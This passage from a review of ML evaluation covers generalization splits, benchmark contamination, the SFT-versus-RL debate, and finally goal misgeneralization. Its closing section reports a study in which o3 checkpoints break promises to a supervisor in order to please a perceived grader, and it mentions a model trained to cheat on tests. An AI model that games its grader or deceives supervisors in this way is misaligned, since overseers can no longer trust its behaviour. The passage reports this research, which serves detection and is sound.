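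*Beyond IID* introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets with random, time-based or grouped splits. Grouped splits divide the data by source, such as hospital or customer. The study used the benchmark to test tabular foundation models, which are pretrained models like TabPFN. These models had done very well on earlier benchmarks, nearly all of which used random splits.

The foundation models also did best on BeyondArena's small datasets and random splits. On grouped, time-based and large datasets, older kinds of model did better than them after tuning. But most of the foundation models' apparent weakness on time-based splits was due to dataset size, because 57% of the time-based datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. In an analysis that accounted for size, dimension and feature types together, only large datasets and grouped splits were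 still significantly associated with worse results for the foundation models.

Some of the benchmark's rules affect these rankings. Two of the foundation models could not run on the largest datasets, so the benchmark gave them the score of an untuned random forest there. For some grouped datasets, it removed the column that identifies the group, to keep models from memorizing it. Leaving the column in changed the ranking considerably ($\tau = 0.43$) and helped TabPFN-2.6 in particular. Several people who wrote *Beyond IID* also helped develop the foundation models it tests, which makes its unfavourable results for those models more convincing.

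The newer model TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed the lead that tuned combinations of neural networks still hold on grouped, time-based and large datasets, according to its developers' report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). In the report, it matches the best of these combinations on grouped and time-based splits of datasets with up to 100,000 rows. The developers left the group column in for some of the grouped datasets, so part of the improvement there may come from this change in procedure. An independent study of data scaling by Rubachev and colleagues supports the progress on large tables, finding that TabPFN-3.5 gained more consistently from extra training rows than TabPFN-3 did.

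### Molecules on both sides of the split

*Beyond IID* also shows how a random split can make a scientific problem look solved. In the musk dataset, a model predicts whether a molecule smells of musk. A molecule can bend into many shapes, and each shape has its own row with the molecule's label. A chemist would use such a model on new molecules, so the benchmark keeps all shapes of a molecule on the same side of the split.

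A random split puts some shapes of a molecule in the training set and others in the test set, so the model only has to recognize a molecule it has already seen. Almost all of the six models tested had an error of about zero on the random split, and the correlation between the six models' rankings on the random and grouped splits was 0.60. A random split also made the task much easier on a dataset of running times for algorithms that solve logic problems, where the correlation was 0.49.

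At 0.60, about one pair of models in five swaps order. Some of these swaps are noise, because models whose errors are all near zero can't be ranked reliably. The study covers only two datasets, chosen as illustrations, so it doesn't show how often a random split misleads chemists. But the cause is general, and the near-identical windows in sensor recordings allow the same shortcut.

### Standard, random and adversarial splits

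Language researchers have argued about the related habit of reusing one fixed split of a dataset for decades. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) retested nine programs that label words by part of speech, each of which had claimed the best result on the same standard split. The published results held up on that split, but some of the rankings did not hold up reliably on new random splits. Gorman and Bedrick recommended evaluating on randomly generated splits.

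Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits are too optimistic as well. They tried deliberately biased splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, and adversarial splits that make the training and test sets as different as possible. Even these often underestimated models' errors on newly collected text. They prefer several independent test sets, or several biased splits where new data are too expensive.

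Repeated random splits show whether a ranking depends on one particular split, but every test set still comes from the same collection of text. New or biased test sets show whether the ranking holds when the data changes. But a biased split can miss the change that matters, and the audit of domain generalization benchmarks found that many shifted test sets do.

### Weak baselines and saturated splits

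A new method can look good because it is compared with a poor baseline. In DomainBed, well-tuned ERM matched methods previously reported to improve on it. On COGS, better training raised the published baseline from 35% to 81%. Wu and colleagues list other methods' scores on the same benchmark, including 75% for a meta-learning method by Conklin and colleagues and 82% for a method by Akyürek and Andreas that adds a dictionary of word translations. Both scores are at least 40 points above the old baseline, but the first is six points below the new one and the second is only one point above it. Adding these ideas to the stronger baseline might still help, but the published scores don't show whether it would.

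The same thing happened with gSCAN, a version of SCAN in which an agent on a grid must carry out commands such as "walk to a red circle hesitantly". Its original baseline, a recurrent network, did badly on most of the generalization splits, and several teams designed special methods for them. Qiu, Hu and colleagues then tried a general-purpose Transformer in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021). It was of a type already common for tasks with images and text, with attention from the words to the grid and from the grid to the words.

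| gSCAN test set | Original baseline | Best specialized method | General-purpose Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.7% | 98.6% | 99.95% |
| Yellow squares, named by colour and shape | 55.0% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5% | 81.1% | 99.3% |
| Circles that are "small" only by comparison | 35.0% | 87.3% | 99.0% |
| Heavy squares that need two pushes | 92.5% | 99.3% | 99.98% |
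| Targets to the south-west | 0.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| "Cautiously", seen once in training | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| "Pull" combined with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 33.6% | 22.2% |

On five of the eight test sets, including the random one, the Transformer leaves almost no room for a better network to show its advantage. The other three leave plenty of room, but they mostly test skills other than connecting words to a scene. On the two splits with adverbs, the Transformer usually reached the right object (98% and 88% of the time) but failed to move in the right manner. A researcher interested in how models connect words to a scene would therefore learn little from any of the eight.

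Qiu and colleagues therefore added commands that describe an object by its position, such as "a blue square north of a red circle". They compared their Transformer with a version whose encoder had no attention between the words and the grid.

| Test set | With cross-attention | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Original, random | 99.95% | 96.7% |
| Original, red squares | 99.3% | 32.4% |
| New, random | 94.7% | 92.7% |
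| New, targets north of the reference object | 59.3% | 86.3% |
| New, targets south-west of it | 49.5% | 87.1% |

Cross-attention appears essential on the original splits, but it lowers scores by 27 to 38 points on the two sets with new relative positions, even though the network with it does slightly better in distribution. The old baseline also beats the Transformer on these two sets, scoring about 81% on each. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the more flexible network overfits the relations it saw in training.

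Training on less data can also separate models once a split is saturated. With cross-attention, accuracy on most gSCAN splits fell sharply when the training set was cut below about 40% of its original 360,000 examples. Accuracy on the original splits fell sharply below about 70% of the training examples when the model had no cross-attention.

### What a results table should report

A results table should give IID accuracy next to generalization accuracy, because a low generalization score means little if the model never learned the task. One of the six models that Sun and colleagues tested scored 12.3% on SCAN's random split, so its scores near zero on the other SCAN splits are not evidence about generalization. Similarly, the network NSEN scored 2.8% on CFQ's MCD splits, but Furrer and colleagues never got it above 56.6% on a random split.

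Papers should also report the number of seeds and a measure of spread with each score. Furrer and colleagues reported a new record of 42.1% on CFQ for T5-11B with a simpler query notation, with a 95% interval of ±9.1 points. The same model had scored 40.9% without the new notation, which is within that interval, so the experiment can't show whether the notation helped.

Some methods need more runs than others to measure their average performance equally precisely. In the results *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports for TabReD's house-price data, one neural network had a standard deviation about ten times as large as XGBoost's, so it would need about a hundred times as many runs.

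The selection rule matters because published comparisons often combine scores obtained under different rules. In Wu and colleagues' table of COGS results, the highest score, 88%, belongs to a model whose developers tuned it on examples from the generalization set. Most of the other models were not tuned this way. The table should therefore state which data each model's developers used to choose settings and checkpoints.

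The tuning budget is the number of settings the developer tried for each method, including the baseline. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies across settings with a standard deviation of five points. If a developer tries 54 settings of one method and two of the other, and picks the setting with the highest test score for each, the first method will score about 8.6 points higher on average.

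With all of this in the table, a reader can judge a claimed improvement. Here is an invented example:

| Method | Settings tried | Chosen on | Seeds | IID accuracy | Generalization accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | Generalization validation set | 10 | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 62% ± 6 |
| New method | 50 | Generalization validation set | 10 | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 70% ± 5 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds. The new method leads by eight points, and the 95% interval for that lead runs from about 3 to 13. With three seeds and the same averages, the interval would run from about −5 to 21, and the reader couldn't tell whether the new method was better.

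## What counts as a generalization split for a model trained on much of the internet?

To build a generalization split, a developer has to know what the training data lack. Lake and Baroni knew this for SCAN because they generated the commands themselves and trained their networks on nothing else. Large language models learn from trillions of words, mostly from the web, and their developers rarely publish that text and can't check all of it themselves. If the training text included the supposedly new test items, the split is in effect an IID split.

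T5-base scored 99.5% on SCAN's "add jump" split, but the split may not test generalization for this model. Before seeing any SCAN commands, T5 had learned from a huge sample of English web pages, which use "jump" in all sorts of phrases.

### Held-out words that were not new

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, measured how much exposure to words during pretraining affects results on COGS. The COGS training set never uses "hedgehog" as an object, but T5's pretraining text almost certainly does.

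In one experiment, they replaced each controlled word with an invented string such as "bahufowu" and searched the pretraining text to confirm that the string never occurs there. In the other, they replaced each word with a new token added to T5's vocabulary after pretraining. They also tested each replacement in the role it had in training, as in "The bahufowu ate the donut", to see whether T5 could handle the replacements at all.

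| Controlled words | IID test | Familiar role | New role | Whole generalization set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 99.8% | 97% | 96% | 83% |
| Invented strings | 99.8% | 70–78% | 74–80% | 64–69% |
| New tokens, random starting vectors | 99.8% | 79% | 37% | 32% |
| New tokens, averaged starting vectors | 99.9% | 38% | 7% | 6% |

The IID score stays the same because the IID test doesn't contain the controlled words. T5 scored 14 to 19 points lower on the full generalization set when those words were invented strings. Kim and colleagues interpret this drop as the amount by which earlier studies overestimated T5's generalization. But T5 made just as many errors with these strings in familiar roles as in new ones, so most of the drop may come from difficulty handling odd strings.

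The new tokens with random vectors are better evidence. T5 got 79% right in the familiar role and 37% in the new one. But a random vector is unlike anything in T5's pretraining, so the score in the new role is best read as a lower bound. A smaller T5 scored 75% with such tokens when it had no pretraining and 28% after full pretraining, so pretraining can make a network worse at using a new symbol.

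Pretraining must help in some way besides exposing models to the test words. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, pretrained models only on non-English text or only on program code, both of which are unlikely to contain many English sentences with the test words. These models still generalized better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch.

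### Taking the drawings out of the training data

The most direct test is to remove something from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether it can still handle what was removed. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) applies this test to image style in CLIP, a kind of model that learns from web images and their captions. CLIP does much better on sketches and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet's photographs, and many researchers had taken this as evidence of OOD generalization.

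Some of the same researchers had earlier removed close copies of the test images from CLIP's training data, and CLIP still did well. Their new paper calls such copies sample contamination, and uses domain contamination to mean other training images in the same style as the test images. Removing the copies had left at least 11 million renditions, the paper's term for drawings, paintings and similar images.

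To remove all of them, the team labelled 19,000 images by hand and trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions. They applied the classifiers to 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. At least 7.9% were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The team kept the 57 million images that were most clearly photographs, and also removed misplaced images from the test sets. They then trained the same CLIP network on different sets of 57 million images:

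| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The first two networks nearly tie on photographs but differ by 23 points on renditions. On most rendition tests, the network trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as one trained on a random sample. This ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger sets.

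So less than half of the apparent robustness remained, but that part is real. Networks trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

This experiment requires a public training set, a classifier to identify the data to remove, and enough computing power to retrain the model. Outsiders can't run it on a leading company's models, and most tests of those models use weaker substitutes.

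### Searching for copies

If the training data are public, researchers can at least search them for the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for wording shared with 513 MMLU questions and classed 13.8% of them as contaminated.

A search for matching words misses rephrased questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) searched the public training data of the Olmo models for items with the same content as a test item but different wording. They found such duplicates for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises.

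Even a perfect search for duplicates can't establish that a test measures generalization. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes cases where the training data included the documents the test questions were based on, but not the questions themselves. This is common in fields such as law and clinical genomics, where the correct answers usually come from public records. In other cases, a question asks the model to predict an event that happened before its training ended, so the model only has to recall it.

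### Altered versions of known problems

Researchers who can't see the training data can change a familiar problem and check whether the model still solves it. If the numbers change, the model should still succeed if it has learned the method, but not if it has memorized the answer.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), who added a single irrelevant clause to GSM8K's school mathematics problems and reported losses of up to 65%. Those were older models, and an irrelevant clause may distract even a model that has never seen the original problem.

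The MMLU study also reworded 100 of its questions to refer to things indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell by 7 points overall, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics, where the search had also found high contamination. This suggests that contamination may have raised the original scores. But the 100 questions covered six subjects, with fewer than 20 per subject on average, and indirect wording is harder to understand even for someone who has never seen the question.

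A drop in accuracy on altered problems can come from memorization of the originals or from the changes making the problems harder. To tell which, a researcher needs a comparison group, such as people or models that can't have seen the originals. If a model's accuracy doesn't drop, the researcher can rule out reliance on the exact wording, but the model may still have trained on many similar problems.

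### Tests written after the cutoff

A model can't have memorized a question that didn't exist when its training data were collected. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses this to test AI agents on biomedical research. All of its tasks come from papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest training cutoff reported by the tested models' developers. It checked preprint servers as well as journals, and rejected 95 candidate papers because an earlier version was already public. It excluded older papers, rather than telling models to ignore later knowledge, because models given that instruction still use the knowledge.

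The cutoff date is only the developer's statement, and *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that it doesn't list every document in the training data. The study also compared one model's forecasts for periods before and after its cutoff. Forecasts for the earlier periods did 1.6 points better, but the 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 8.5, and the topics may also have differed in difficulty.

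*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) controls for problem difficulty by comparing several models with different cutoffs on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems with known release dates. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed a significant break in accuracy at their own cutoff (p = 0.023 and 0.017), and no model showed one at another model's cutoff. If the problems had simply become harder on those dates, the other models should have shown the break too.

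Tests of newer models have found less evidence of contamination. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden drop on later programming problems for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, it averaged over all the problems after each year, which would smooth out a small drop. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, found that they did not consistently score higher on older tasks than on newer ones of the same difficulty. An agent using o4-mini scored 65 on easy tasks from before the model's cutoff and 42 on later ones, but on hard tasks it scored 12 before and 20 after. With only 40 tasks, the uncertainties were as large as 21 points.

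The questions in a post-cutoff test are new, but they may be of kinds the model has already seen. This month's programming contest probably resembles last year's, so it is closer to a fresh IID test set, like the re-collected ImageNet, than to a length split. A late date protects against what Mayilvahanan and colleagues call sample contamination, but not against domain contamination. The test also stops being post-cutoff for new models once developers train them on later data.

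### Private questions and repeated tries

Test makers can also keep questions secret. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes 2,700 very hard public questions and a private set for measuring how much models have overfitted to the public ones. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, its developer probably trained it on the public questions, directly or indirectly.

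A small gap between public and private scores is weak evidence that a model generalizes beyond the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on rephrased items from a benchmark raised accuracy on *other* items from that benchmark by up to 22 points, and by 10 or 11 points at realistic levels of contamination. Accuracy on similar benchmarks mostly didn't improve. Scores on a private set in the same style as the public one would also rise, even though the model had only become better at that benchmark.

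For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They published about a fifth of the prompts and kept the rest private. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related variants. They measured how often a model was right on a single try, and how often it succeeded consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

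The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged only 85.8% on the consistency measure. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' remaining errors.

Part of this fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, and 16 in a row 61%, so the lower score is not evidence that the variants are harder or less familiar than the original prompts. The measure is useful for separating models that nearly tie. The five models score within two points of each other on single tries, but their consistency scores range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

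The exam's easy tasks were also chosen to find weaknesses rather than sampled at random. Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions around a prompt that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model fails on everyday questions.

### Fine-tuning the same model in two ways

Researchers can also control fine-tuning, even when they know little about pretraining. If they fine-tune copies of one pretrained model in different ways, the copies all share the same unknown pretraining, so any difference between them must come from the fine-tuning.

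The most disputed comparison is between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In RL, it generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model combines four cards into a sum that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. In the navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" in training and "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the rule. The table gives accuracy under the unfamiliar rule:

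| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The largest gap, on text navigation, comes mostly from forgetting. Before SFT, the model could follow "left" and "right" 80.8% of the time, and it lost that ability during SFT. "OOD" here means outside the fine-tuning data, and pretraining had probably covered both ways of giving directions.

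### Replies to "SFT memorizes"

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blamed the fixed instructions in the training data. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, they trained models with the moves named "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with other names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

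A Qwen model trained on bare answers solved 98% of the familiar puzzles and none of those with renamed moves. But when the researchers gave it the new names and scored its answers by the old ones, it succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles and was ignoring the instructions, which had never varied in training. They then varied the names during training, and in some runs also used examples that included written reasoning:

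| Training | Familiar puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, answers only, varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT, with reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Varied names fixed the instruction problem, but the harder puzzles also required reasoning examples. This is strong evidence that SFT itself doesn't cause the failure. The comparison with RL is less fair, because Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoints with the best average over these same tests, which is oracle selection. The reasoning examples also came from a model that had learned the puzzles through RL, so SFT may have passed on what that model had learned.

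Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that the length of training was another cause, as with COGS. They fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with long written reasoning. On several other tasks, accuracy fell below its starting point and then rose above it, so a short run would have made the fine-tuning look harmful.

In one comparison, two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model trained for the same number of steps, one going through 20,480 examples once and the other going through about 2,500 examples eight times. They scored 92.9% and 94.9% on the mathematics test MATH500, but 46.8% and 59.9% on graduate-level science questions. A harder mathematics test was enough to reveal the difference, as the two copies scored 48.0% and 61.7% on competition problems. Longer training on reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful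 requests.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared two models whose in-distribution scores were closer. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with RL and another with SFT on answers from a larger model. Across five mathematics tests, the RL model averaged 50.9 and the SFT model 50.3. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they scored 45.7 and 1.1. A score of 1.1 is well below chance on a multiple-choice test, so the SFT model may often have failed to give its answer in the expected form. On another broad set of reasoning tasks, the two models scored 42.9 and 42.1.

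RL had also learned from more data than SFT, using eight attempts at each problem where SFT used one correct answer. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many answers as RL had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it did about as well as RL on average across 12 tasks outside mathematics. It did better than RL when 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger one. The larger datasets contained more of the rarely used solution methods, which the team thinks are what carried over to other subjects. As in the study by Lin and colleagues, the best SFT result depended on answers from a model that had already been trained with RL.

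The replies largely refute the claim that SFT can only memorize, but they support the narrower claim that RL tends to generalize better when SFT has fewer or less varied examples.

### Skills with known training data

Experiments with artificial tasks can control more of what a model has learned, but their results conflict on whether RL teaches new combinations of skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that RL produced new strategies once the model had learned the separate skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that the separate skills weren't enough. After a model had learned to solve single arithmetic problems, RL on chains of three to five of them brought no improvement unless the earlier SFT had included some chains of two.

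A plausible reason is that RL can only reinforce successes. If a model never completes a three-part chain, it gets no reward to learn from. Whether it ever succeeds depends on the task and the model's starting skill, so both results could be right.

Success can also be uneven across types of new problems, which a single generalization score can hide. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with new structures, but it remained weak on expressions that nest mostly to the right.

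Such experiments can identify causes because the researchers know which combinations are new. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which uses artificial string-editing tasks, warns that these tasks don't replace real benchmarks.

### Same reward, different goals

Models that tie in training can also differ in the goals they pursue. In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents with RL to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so an agent that headed for the coin and an agent that just ran right would earn the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

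*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tries to distinguish a model that does what its developers want from one that does whatever it expects its grader to reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. As long as it rewards what the developers want, the two models behave identically. More varied training tasks may not separate them either, because a model that predicts the grader correctly will score well on those too.

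Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about the grader. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The grader's preference wasn't simply stated in the prompt, because a model might then recognize the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

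They applied this to an early and a late checkpoint from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would break its promise more often in the right-hand column. Both checkpoints broke it less often there, and the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, though the increase varied between evaluations. The models' preferences changed much less during training when the documents contrasted two parties other than the grader.

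The method also detected a tendency that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 points on average in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

As a side effect, fine-tuning on either set of documents made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises, perhaps because both sets mention honesty so often. Comparing two copies with opposite beliefs removes any effect the two sets have in common. The early and late checkpoints do not have equal reward, since they come from different stages of training. But a developer could apply the same procedure to two models that do have equal reward, where the training scores would give no reason to prefer either one.
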